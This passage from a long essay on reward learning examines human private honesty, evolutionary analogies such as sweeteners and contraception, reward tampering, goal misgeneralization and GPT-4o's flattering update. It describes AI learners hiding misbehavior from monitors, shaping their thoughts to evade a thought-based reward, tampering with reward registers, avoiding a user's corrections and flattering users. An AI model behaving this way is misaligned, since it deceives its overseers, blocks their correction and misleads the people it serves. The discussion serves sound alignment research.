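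Byrnes argues against others' hope that learning will favor "follow the rules" over a more complex rule with an exception for when nobody is watching. He points out that today's learners already handle such exceptions. For example, a program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. Christiano has said he is most optimistic about a reward function that gets smarter along with the learner. Byrnes grants that AI assistants might catch much more misbehavior, but says that unless they catch all of it, the AI will still learn to want to avoid getting caught. Even if he is right, better monitoring might still stop the AI from acting on that desire.

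The human evidence doesn't show that honesty in private requires a reward for thoughts. A child whose parents punish the lies they notice may come to dislike lying in general and still dislike it as an adult. But the textbook learning rule predicts that this dislike would fade if the person got away with lies. Suppose lying has a value of −5, each undetected lie brings a reward of 4, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first undetected lie raises the value to −4.1, and the eighth raises it above 0.

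The evidence on whether honesty fades this way is mixed. Among 111 students who took part twice in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment, the share who claimed 4 or 5 francs rose from 52 to 77 percent. Abeler and colleagues found that people who reported many times, in some cases 50, claimed less, possibly because a long run of high numbers would suggest they were lying. *The truth about lies* (2019), which pools 565 experiments, calls the findings on when people cheat partly contradictory.

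### Other explanations for private honesty

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2020), in *The sense of should*, also think that the wish for a good reputation can't explain all conformity, and note that people who break norms are often popular. They propose that people feel obliged to do what others expect because surprising others makes their reactions harder to predict, and the brain then has to use energy to learn what they will do next. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so evolution would have favored avoiding such surprises. People learn to feel anxious before they violate an expectation.

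This theory and Approval Reward make different predictions when people would admire an act that they don't expect. Suppose nobody expects a shy employee to defend a colleague, but everyone he respects would be impressed if he did. Approval Reward should motivate him to do it, while the sense of should would hold him back. Most people would probably feel both influences, so an experiment would have to separately vary how expected and how admired an act is.

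Theriault and colleagues' theory has trouble explaining why people avoid lying in private, because an undiscovered lie doesn't make anyone less predictable. They could reply that the anxiety carries over from public situations, much as Byrnes says imagined approval does. Abeler and colleagues shifted participants' beliefs about how often others reported the high payoff by over 20 percentage points, but the participants' honesty hardly changed. This is evidence against simple imitation, but weaker evidence against the sense of should, which concerns what others expect of you rather than what they do.

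Another view is that people mostly seek status and behave well to get it. Byrnes thinks status-seeking is one effect of Approval Reward, and admits that the two ideas usually predict the same behavior. Their predictions should differ when someone stands up for a principle and expects only scorn. He also notes that people may care how a fictional character would judge them, even though the character's approval can't raise their status. But an advocate of the status theory could say that such people are following habits that usually bring status.

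Culture determines much of what people consider honest or shameful. According to Ethics Unwrapped, people in Switzerland and Norway were the most likely to report the lost wallets, and people in China and Morocco the least. The country made much less difference in the die experiments. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have taught people norms since early in human history. If so, culture supplies the norms, and Approval Reward makes people care about them.

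Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a more specialized alternative, in which people have a built-in system for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing those who don't. With such a system, people would obey rules whether or not they admired anyone who held them. Researchers could test this by teaching people an arbitrary rule and varying whether it came from someone they admired. If people followed the rule in private only when they admired the person who taught it, that would favor Byrnes's explanation.

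Punishment is harder to explain with Approval Reward. One reader pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes accepted the point and suggested that people first get angry at those who make their lives worse. Others then learn that anger at an act shows disapproval of it, and they can display anger to impress the people they admire. He has not worked out the first step in detail.

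### What psychopathy can show

If Approval Reward keeps people honest in private, people who lack it should behave more like a behavior-only learner. Byrnes thinks some people with psychopathy, a condition that involves little guilt or concern for others, are close to this. He suggests that their bodies react weakly to events, and that this weakens social rewards but leaves hunger and most other drives at normal strength. They would want the same things as other people but treat norms as obstacles to get around.

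Byrnes uses this idea to explain an observation by the psychologist Martha Stout, who regards frequent appeals for pity as a warning sign of psychopathy. Most people dislike looking pitiful to those they admire. Someone with no Approval Reward would not mind, and could appeal for pity whenever it worked.

The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks the same people also have a weak Sympathy Reward, his name for a reward that makes other people's happiness feel good and their suffering feel bad. This weakness alone could explain their callousness. Weak bodily reactions might also make them less afraid of punishment, and therefore reckless as well as dishonest, whereas a capable behavior-only AI would be careful.

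Some people with psychopathy also pursue power and prestige, which seems odd if they don't care about approval. Byrnes replies that the wish to dominate comes from a different drive, which may be strong in them. That may be right, but he says he mostly hasn't thought this drive through, and adding a drive makes his account harder to refute. One of his readers said she felt almost no guilt or concern for others but was very sensitive to what people thought of her. Byrnes suggested that she might feel guilt without recognizing it. A single self-description can't settle this, but it raises the possibility that the wish for approval and the capacity for guilt are separate.

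The private die roll would be a useful test. If Byrnes is right, people with strong psychopathic traits should lie much more than others when nobody can check the roll, and the difference should shrink when someone can. To separate the effects of approval and sympathy, researchers would also need people who have one without the other, and would have to measure each independently of the person's honesty.

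### Could engineers copy it?

Nobody has found the circuit that Byrnes describes. He thinks it involves small, still unidentified groups of cells in the hypothalamus, and he calls this part of his theory speculative. If he is wrong about the mechanism, people still behave well in private, but engineers have no design to copy.

A reward that depends on a learner's thoughts also gives the learner a reason to control them. Byrnes lists several ways people escape the pain of disapproval. They can avoid thinking about the person who would disapprove, decide that this person is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuade themselves that the person would approve after all. Over time, they can also find new friends. The people who didn't click the button in Kuang and colleagues' experiment may have been doing something similar. An AI could learn to plan a deception without forming the thought that its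 reward function penalizes, and it might be much better at this than people.

The programmer would also have to connect the reward to the right concepts. To reward approval, the reward function would have to detect, somewhere in a learned world model, the idea that a person is pleased with the AI. Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this yet. A slight mistake might lead the AI to care about teddy bears' feelings or fail to care about people's.

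People learn about approval while they are small, weak and dependent on others, and they spend their lives among people of roughly equal ability. An AI would have no such childhood and might think far faster than anyone around it. Byrnes worries that human honesty may rely on a slight suspicion that someone could find out, and that a sufficiently capable AI would have no reason to share that suspicion.

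He is hopeful that pride can be sturdier than the fear of getting caught. He says he would hate to be caught in a lie, even one the other person wouldn't mind, but isn't much bothered when people think less of him for disagreeing with them. He takes this to mean he cares about being honest, not just about being liked. And someone who wants to live up to a fictional hero can't manipulate the hero into approving of them. But this is one person's account of his own motives, and people with unchecked power often behave badly.

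If Byrnes is right, private honesty comes mainly from the reward function, so programmers would have to include a reward for honest thoughts. A company might leave it out because it is hard to build or makes the product less competitive. The temptation to hide misbehavior, however, requires only that the reward function miss some misbehavior and that the learner can tell when this will happen.

Private honesty is common among people, but the averages are a poor guide to how an AI would behave. About 39 percent of the students in Zurich seem to have been honest, and up to 22 percent would have lied as much as they could. A million copies of one AI would not have this mixture. If the copies' shared values favored lying when it was safe, all of them would be inclined to lie.

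## Sweeteners and contraception

If Byrnes is right, people are honest in private because evolution happened to build in a reward that makes them so. Evolution also built in rewards for sweetness and sex, and people now use artificial sweeteners and contraception to get both without the calories or the children. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use these examples in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that a powerful AI would not want what its makers trained it to want.

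### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares start with animals that can't plan far ahead. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that a squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and leave descendants. Such a plan takes a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could have had one. So natural selection favored squirrels with an urge to hide nuts. The urge is crude, since squirrels lose more than 70 percent of what they hide. Beavers likewise plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak if an experimenter has made it silent.

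Human tastes have a similar history. Calories helped our ancestors reproduce, and sweet food usually contained calories. Genes could fairly easily link a sweet taste to the brain's existing reward system. To reward good nutrition itself, they would also have had to encode the concept of nutrition and some knowledge of which foods provide it. Sweetness therefore became the reward, two steps removed from reproduction. This worked until people could make ice cream and sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories. Contraception similarly lets people have sex without having children.

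In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) summarizes them as concluding that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that selection or training produced it.

Elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI with the example of a machine trained to paint a barn red. The machine might come to like bright colors, smooth arm movements or its owner's approving looks. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behavior in a more intelligent machine with more control over its surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI to end up with a jumble of such motives.

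As evidence that people don't simply want to reproduce, they note that sperm and egg banks have never attracted large numbers of people. They also ran an informal online poll offering a million children, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes, for a dollar. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, about 51 percent accepted. At $10,000, only 30 percent did. The supplement equates the offer with having 21,739 children, which is a million divided by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so about 43,000 would be closer.

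Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously. The respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers, and some may have refused because the offer came from a "shady superbeing". But someone who wanted above all to spread their genes would have eagerly accepted the offer.

### What people do now

Low-calorie sweeteners and contraception are both widely used. In an American health survey from 2009 to 2012, about 41 percent of adults and 25 percent of children reported consuming low-calorie sweeteners. The United Nations estimated that 966 million women, about half of all women of reproductive age, used some method of contraception in 2021. It also estimates that births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the 1950s to about 2.3 in 2024. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75, far below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable without migration.

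Contraception is only part of the reason birth rates have fallen. In France they were already dropping around 1800, long before the pill. More children also survive now, so the number who grow up has fallen less than the number of births.

People also say they want more children than they have. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 45 percent of Americans said the ideal family has three or more children, while American women were having about 1.6 on average. In a United Nations survey of 14 countries, published in 2025, 39 percent of respondents said that money had limited the size of their family or that they expected it to. Stating an ideal requires no sacrifice, so these answers may exaggerate how much people would give up to have another child. Still, low birth rates are poor evidence that people have stopped wanting children.

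### Which gap each example shows

Sweeteners show a mismatch between what natural selection favors and the rewards that evolved, not between those rewards and what a person learns to want. If a learner's reward is simply the sweetness of what it eats or drinks, learning to want sweeteners is consistent with that reward.

| Food or drink | Calories | Sweetness, and so reward | Value after long experience |
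|---|---|---|---|
| Unripe fruit | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Ripe fruit | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Diet drink | 0 | 8 | 8 |

When only fruit is available, the learner gets the most calories by choosing the option with the highest value. Once the diet drink is available, that option is the drink, which has no calories. All three value estimates are correct, and more experience would only confirm them. The problem is entirely in the reward function, which doesn't measure calories.

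The real reward function is probably more complicated. Cantin's hungry rats worked nearly twice as hard for sugar as for saccharin, so they seem to have responded to more than sweetness. Most people who buy diet drinks know that they have no calories and choose them for that reason. Where food is plentiful, drinking them may not reduce the number of children people have. Ice cream is a better example of an evolved reward leading people toward something bad for them.

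Contraception is harder to classify. Sexual pleasure doesn't depend on conception, so a couple using contraception still gets the evolved reward, just as the drinker still gets the sweetness. But this pleasure doesn't explain why they try to prevent pregnancy. They may want to finish a degree, save for a home or look after the children they already have. These are learned goals, which presumably grew out of other evolved rewards such as comfort and approval.

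A goal like this departs from the reward function only if it makes someone miss something that would have been more rewarding. That could be true of a person who never has children but would have loved being a parent. They would be like the learner in the earlier example that never presses the button and so never finds out how rewarding it is. We don't know how common this is, because nobody can measure the reward they missed. Many people who use contraception already have children or plan to have them later. Contraception therefore mainly shows the same gap as sweeteners, along with an unknown amount of goal misgeneralization.

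The sperm bank also fits the first gap, because people did not evolve a reward for having children they will never meet. Raising an adopted child, by contrast, can trigger the rewards of parenthood even though the child carries none of the adoptive parents' genes.

### Did evolution train people?

Several critics object that evolution is a bad model of AI training. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution changes only the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and its rewards. The brain then learns over a lifetime, and most of what it has learned disappears when the person dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes over 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one small adjustment per generation. AI developers train the learner itself, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result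 and then slightly adjusting the starting point.

Pope also regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs of the same system on different data, so their different desires are unsurprising. People alive today grew up in the modern environment, so he denies that they were trained in the ancestral one and then moved. On this view, people love ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, which is how reinforcement learning should work.

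Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, make a similar point about control in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They note that the genome contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, so evolution can influence motives only coarsely. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter. They consider this closer to how a brain learns than evolution is, and think such learning is predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

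This example is less reassuring than they suggest. Medieval merchants lived under such a ban and found ways around it, such as disguising interest as profit on currency exchange. Their upbringing may have taught them that charging interest was wrong, but it didn't stop them from looking for loopholes.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, argues that gradient descent is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because a breeder has a result in mind, looks at each generation and can change course. Christiano has suggested that if friendly people carefully bred humans for friendliness, the method might keep working until the descendants were far more capable than anyone today. But a breeder can select only for what she can observe, and capable enough descendants might learn to look friendly without being friendly.

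Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, gives evolution's role to a human programmer. He compares the genome to the code for a learning program, a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained system. He expects engineers to design the learning algorithm themselves, just as they designed aircraft by studying birds and aerodynamics rather than by breeding flying machines. They would then write a reward function, starting with whatever was easy and obvious, and improve it by trial and error.

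Byrnes doesn't say that this would make an AGI safer. He expects that getting reward and learned values to match will be very difficult, whether people or an automated search designs the learner. His comparison and Barnett and colleagues' both favor evidence about learning within a lifetime, such as addiction and flattery.

### Answers to the critics

Pope argues that once we understand why evolution failed, and see that AI developers won't repeat the mistake, we should stop citing evolution altogether. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap". The same standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because the details always differ. Evolution does show that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else. But Pope asked which mechanisms evolution and AI training share, and we have to know that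 to say how likely this outcome is in AI.

The idea of separate training runs also doesn't fit contraception perfectly. In the 1960s, millions of women who had grown up without the pill started taking it as adults. A new option was enough to change their behavior, without a new upbringing. Pope could reply that the pill served goals they already had, such as delaying a pregnancy. If so, their learned goals carried over to the new situation quite well, but the link between sex and reproduction that evolution had relied on did not.

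Another dispute is about which concepts a reward can use. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that evolution couldn't have made people want genetic fitness because our ancestors had no such concept. Today's AI systems do learn about human values during training, so developers may be able to use rewards to make them care about those values. One critic replied that our ancestors certainly knew what grandchildren were, so if a missing concept had been the only obstacle, evolution could have made people plan above all for having many grandchildren.

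Pope's point is also weaker for brain-like AGI than for language models. Byrnes expects such an AGI to build its world model from scratch, so when its programmers write the reward function, the AGI has no concept of a person yet, let alone of human welfare. The programmers would have to find these concepts later, as they formed, or reward something simpler that they could detect from the start, as evolution did with sweetness.

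### Has evolution hit any of its targets?

Some writers think the standard examples leave out evolution's successes. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, points out that people pursue prestige through careers lasting decades, in professions that didn't exist when the drive evolved. Sexual attraction seems to follow simpler features, since a man who learns that a beautiful woman is infertile finds her no less beautiful. Status is much harder to reduce to a list of sights and sounds. People even seek a reputation on internet forums, where they never see each other's faces.

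Tyre later called this post badly written and narrowed its claim. He now argues only that evolution can sometimes get a creature to pursue something abstract over many years, and says this doesn't show that alignment is easy.

Even the narrower claim may rest partly on hindsight. Biologists can define genetic fitness without asking what anyone wants, but "status" may just be our name for whatever people turned out to pursue. The word has to cover both a boy who spends months improving a video game character and a politician who runs for president. One reader said that after learning that grooming is a sign of status in some primates, he did not start looking for chances to be groomed.

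Byrnes doubts that evolution had to supply a concept of status. Someone may want to sit with the popular children and also dream of becoming a movie star without seeing any connection between the two. Approval Reward could produce both wishes, and people would learn how to satisfy it in their own culture. He thinks this mechanism works for some social goals but not for every concept, and not for genetic fitness. Even for social goals, it might fail if future technology got people addicted to flattering digital friends, which would satisfy the wish for approval the way sucralose satisfies the taste for sugar.

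*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures evolutionary success by counting copies of genes. By this measure, humans, evolution's most intelligent product, have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. But the count is little evidence of what people are trying to do. Cattle have also done very well, because people breed them for food. And people with the most control over how many children they have tend to have fewer, the opposite of what we would expect if they were using their intelligence to spread their genes.

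*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out, though, that many people choose to have children when they could spend their time on protected sex and drugs instead. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares accepts that people love their children but says this is different from caring about genes. Most parents would still love a child who somehow swapped a body with DNA for one made of silicon, although almost everything of value by evolution's standard would be gone.

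Soares separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that humans don't maximize genetic fitness, is hard to dispute. The second is that an AI would produce a terrible future if it cared about what is good only in the way that people care about fitness. He argues that a small difference between two goals matters more as a mind gets better at pursuing one of them, because the best outcome for one may be worthless for the other. Contraception gives this some support, because it let people act on a difference between their goals and genetic fitness that had mattered little before. But people still have children, and nobody has seen what happens at the extremes Soares has in mind. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* suggests that the human record is instead evidence for goals that hold up well in new conditions.

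### What a programmer could learn from sweetness

Sweeteners exploit the reward function but leave the learner's value estimates correct. They are therefore better evidence about the mistakes a programmer might make than about what a learner does with a given reward. Any brain-like AGI would have a reward function, and its programmers would have to reward things they could detect in place of what they wanted.

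Sometimes no single reward works, however carefully a programmer chooses it. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes gives the example of a young bird learning its song. Suppose its singing rates 2 out of 10 and looking for food brings a reward of 5. If the reward for singing equals the rating, practice brings only 2, so the bird looks for food just when it most needs to practice. If the reward is 10 minus the rating, practice brings 8, but the bird learns to sing badly. Rewarding improvement doesn't help a slow learner, because a gain of 0.1 a day is much less than the 5 from looking for food. Birds evolved separate reward signals for different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward when the singing is better, while the part that decides whether to practice gets more when the singing is poor.

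Modern contraception spread within two or three generations, which left evolution little time to respond. Programmers could respond much sooner once they noticed a similar problem.

Noticing the problem in time could be harder. Sweetness was a good guide to calories for millions of years, and testing it on any ordinary prehistoric diet would have revealed little wrong. It failed because people became clever enough to invent things like artificial sweeteners. An AGI that could invent faster than people would probably reach this point sooner, and its programmers would have to foresee options that don't exist yet.

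Like the records of social media use, these examples come from ordinary life, where people have plenty else to do. Very large numbers of people accept an evolved reward when technology provides it without its original drawbacks or consequences. But people who drink diet soda still want meals, sleep and friends, because evolution gave them many rewards, several of which fade once the body has had enough. An AGI with a single reward that never faded would lack both of these limits on how far one reward can take over.

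## What artificial learners do in comparable situations

The artificial learners closest to brain-like AGI are two families of programs, MuZero and Dreamer, that learn a model of their world and use it to choose actions. As of late 2026, there seem to be no published experiments testing whether MuZero or Dreamer agents tamper with their own rewards or learn goals their designers didn't intend. Most existing experiments on these questions used "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without modeling the world. The rest of the evidence comes from theory and from language models.

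### How close MuZero and Dreamer come to the brain

Both families have most of the parts of the learner Byrnes describes, including a learned world model, value estimates and something that chooses actions. DeepMind introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Before each move, MuZero tries out sequences of moves in its model and rates where they lead. The model predicts only what planning needs (the rewards, the values and the moves worth considering), not what the board or screen will look like.

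Dreamer plans in advance. It trains inside its own world model, which shifts its choices toward actions that lead to high imagined reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. When it acts in the real environment, it relies on this training and doesn't search ahead at each step.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without playing the game itself. It found diamonds in 0.7 percent of hour-long games, while experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one. A person playing inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, but the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds.

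These agents usually stop learning when training ends, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning. This difference may not last long. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) describes agents that keep adjusting their world models inside each new maze, and compares this to the lasting changes in synapses that are thought to store memories in brains. In the paper's largest two-dimensional maze, the best agent's score rose from 172 to 244, while a human player averaged 201.

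MuZero's model also becomes less accurate the further a course of action departs from the agent's usual behavior. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found this in agents trained on three games. An agent that had never altered its own reward would probably be poor at predicting what would happen if it did.

Other differences from animals are larger. Engineers usually give these agents a single reward, such as a game's score, while an animal has many rewards that change with the state of its body. The agents also have no information about their own design. A Minecraft world contains no register that holds the agent's reward, so Dreamer 4 never had the chance to tamper with one, and we can't infer whether it would. Dreamer 4 also begins by imitating human players, and its later training penalizes it for straying far from that imitation, so its behavior doesn't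 come from reward alone.

### When a planner would tamper

Suppose a robot has ten steps to tidy a room and gets a reward of 1 for each step of tidying, or 10 in total. It could instead spend the first step altering the register where its computer stores the reward. The register would then show 5 for each of the other nine steps, and the room would stay untidy. A planner that maximizes the readings it predicts would tamper, because 45 is more than 10. Another kind of planner predicts the state of the room and scores that state with its current reward function. It would tidy, because tidying scores 10 and leaving the room untidy scores 0.

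In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that idealized reinforcement learning agents would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that alters what they observe. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rats. His remedy, published in 2012, is to define what an agent wants in terms of its world model. He thinks he avoids methamphetamine for the same reason, because he can predict that it would stop him caring about his health and his wife. He concedes that the remedy needs an accurate model, and gives the example of someone who may shoot himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

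In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that scoring the future by the current reward function has a drawback. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on squares that change its reward settings.

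An agent that maximizes its observed reward changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds count, then collects both. An agent that scores the future by its current reward function leaves the settings alone, but it also avoids the user if it foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. The complaint-handling AI in the earlier example similarly avoided rewards that would have changed its goal. Everitt and colleagues solve this by having the agent plan as if its reward function would never change. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

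Another solution is to have the agent treat corrections as evidence of what the user wants, so that it asks the user first. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent's incentive to learn this might be strong enough to make it interrogate the user by force.

All of these agents are idealized, and each maximizes something by definition. The theory describes what a planner would do if its programmer built it to maximize predicted register readings. Turner disputes the assumption that training with reward produces such a planner, which the theory doesn't address. MuZero and Dreamer estimate the reward for an imagined event with a network trained on rewards they received. This is closer to Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which the learner can't evaluate its reward function on events that haven't happened.

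| How the planner scores the future | Tidying | Tampering | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted register readings | 10 | 45 | Tampers |
| Predicted states, by its current reward function | 10 | 0 | Tidies |
| Learned reward predictor, before any tampering | 10 | A guess, perhaps near 0 | Tidies |
| Learned reward predictor, after enough tampering | 10 | 45 | Tampers |

The safer method in the second row requires the planner to have access to its reward function and an explicit world model. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) had already noted that some remedies depend on such a model. A brain-like AGI would have a world model like this, and its programmers could give it access to its reward function, which evolution doesn't seem to have done for animals. But if the reward function scores the room from a camera image,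 the planner might still cover the camera with a picture of a tidy room. Everitt and colleagues treat this kind of tampering with the reward function's input as a separate problem.

A planner can also go wrong without tampering, because of errors in its model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers a learned model whose errors affect which plans are better. It proves that if the planner has a wide enough range of behavior to choose from, the model will almost always rank some plan above another that would actually do better. The proof doesn't establish how much worse the higher-ranked plan would be, and planning over short enough periods keeps the error within limits. To guard against this kind of mistake, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's predictions on ordinary recordings rather than on clips chosen for their success, which would have made the predictions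 too optimistic.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes the closest artificial counterpart to Olds's experiments, which used model-free agents. In a small grid world, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three artificial needs (to see new views, pick things up and open doors), each starting at 0.5 and growing with time. The agent's drive was the sum of the squares of these needs, 0.75 at the start. The agent gained reward when the drive fell, lost reward when the drive rose, and received a further reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal.

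Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gave a reward of 0.75. If the needs then grew by 1/160 per step, each would reach 0.1 after 16 steps, and pressing again would give only 0.03. The agent would already have lost that 0.03 while the needs grew, so repeated presses could never raise its total reward from needs above 0.75. The best policy was to press the button once or twice and still go to the goal, which would have given about twice as much reward as only pressing the button.

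The agents didn't find this policy. Across four training setups, 71 of 80 solved the task without the button, but only 2 of 80 did with it. In a second task, all 20 succeeded without the button and none of 20 did with it.

The agents were not pressing the button frantically, although the result looks like a rat ignoring food for the lever. They would have pressed it 14 percent of the time if they had chosen actions at random. They typically pressed it 6 and 10 percent of the time in two of the setups, and 27 and 19 percent in the other two. They usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door, and their behavior stayed close to random. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, which is different from learning to prefer the button.

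A likely reason is that frequent resets kept the needs so low that picking up the key or opening the door earned almost no reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one setup 11 of 20 agents without needs solved the task, compared with 1 of 20 agents with both needs and the button.

Agents returned to the task when each button press carried a penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 agents solved it, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Shocks similarly led mice to switch from stimulation to fat, though a third kept choosing stimulation. However, Metoyer subtracted the penalty from the task reward, which the button couldn't affect. An AGI that controlled its whole reward signal could cancel the penalty.

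Even without the button, some agents behaved like the Brelands' pig. When their needs grew quickly, they repeatedly picked up the key and dropped it, since each pickup relieved a need. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did this, while none did at 1/160. In recordings of agents whose needs grew even faster, about half or more of all actions were attempts to pick up or drop something. Their other needs stayed high and they lost more reward than they gained, much as the pig ended up short of food.

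The resemblance between these agents and the Brelands' pig is limited. In the second task, only 1 of 80 agents was still picking up the key repeatedly at the end of training, and it solved the task anyway. In the first task, turning off a routine step that rescales the training signal reduced the number of agents showing the behavior from 27 of 60 to 0 of 60. Nothing in the Brelands' account corresponds to that step, so an engineer can't use the pig's behavior to predict which version of an agent will get stuck.

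Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, then tested something like the argument from sweeteners. He had a computer search for useful drives by training agents with 240 combinations, half of them chosen by a method modeled loosely on evolution. The best combination from the evolution-like method helped agents learn, including on a task that the search hadn't used. But when Metoyer added a reset button that had been absent during the search, the agents' average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

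As with sweetness, selection couldn't adapt the reward to an option that didn't exist yet. Twelve rounds of search are a tiny amount of evolution, but more rounds without the button would not have selected for a reward that guarded against it. The experiment also avoids one objection to the evolution analogy, because engineers sometimes use automated searches to design rewards.

### Goals that fitted the training levels

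Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained model-free agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end, skillfully avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. The agents had been rewarded for getting the coin, but during training, running to the right-hand end had earned the same reward.

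In another game, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents still collected keys they would never need before opening the remaining chests. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line, so either color or shape could have identified its goal. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

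Langosco and colleagues compare their agents' behavior to that of people who care more about food and love than about having descendants. The agents are better evidence than the human example about the mismatch between a learner's reward and the goals it learns.

It is debatable whether these agents had goals in the sense that matters for a brain-like AGI. Their networks turned each screen directly into an action, with no model for simulating alternatives. They were more flexible than the overtrained rats, since they could get past obstacles in levels they had never seen, but they couldn't have planned another route if the way right had been blocked. The researchers also tested them without further training, whereas an agent that kept learning would sometimes have touched the coin and been rewarded. When the coin's position varied in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents made the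 mistake much less often.

Later work shows how such goals form and how developers might prevent them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents trained in 25-step games, where monsters made shields useful. In longer games, these agents usually destroyed the monsters but still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training that concentrates on levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In simple grid worlds, this reduced goal misgeneralization more than varying the levels at random.

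*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the closest link to animal learning. Brown and Young trained 108 model-free agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a second object. They then offered every agent many pairs of objects, including some it had never seen. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted the favorite in about 90 percent of new pairs.

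After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when those features no longer earned a reward. If both objects were red, for example, redness gained value, and the agents came to value the new shape much less than they would have otherwise. This resembles blocking in rats and supports the reasoning in the earlier candy example. Brown and Young's method for predicting the agents' preferences draws partly on models of animal learning, though they note that there are other known reasons why neural networks can learn less from later training.

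For model-based agents, the evidence consists only of arguments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent's reward predictor is wrong in a consistent way, a better world model could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes planners with a separate part that can reject badly chosen targets, and argues that this should reduce goal misgeneralization. But that part mainly judges whether the agent can reach a target and what would happen if it did, so it would help less if the agent were wrong about which targets are worth reaching.

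### Flattery and cheating by language models

Among systems in everyday use, language models provide the most evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial liked it and the company went ahead.

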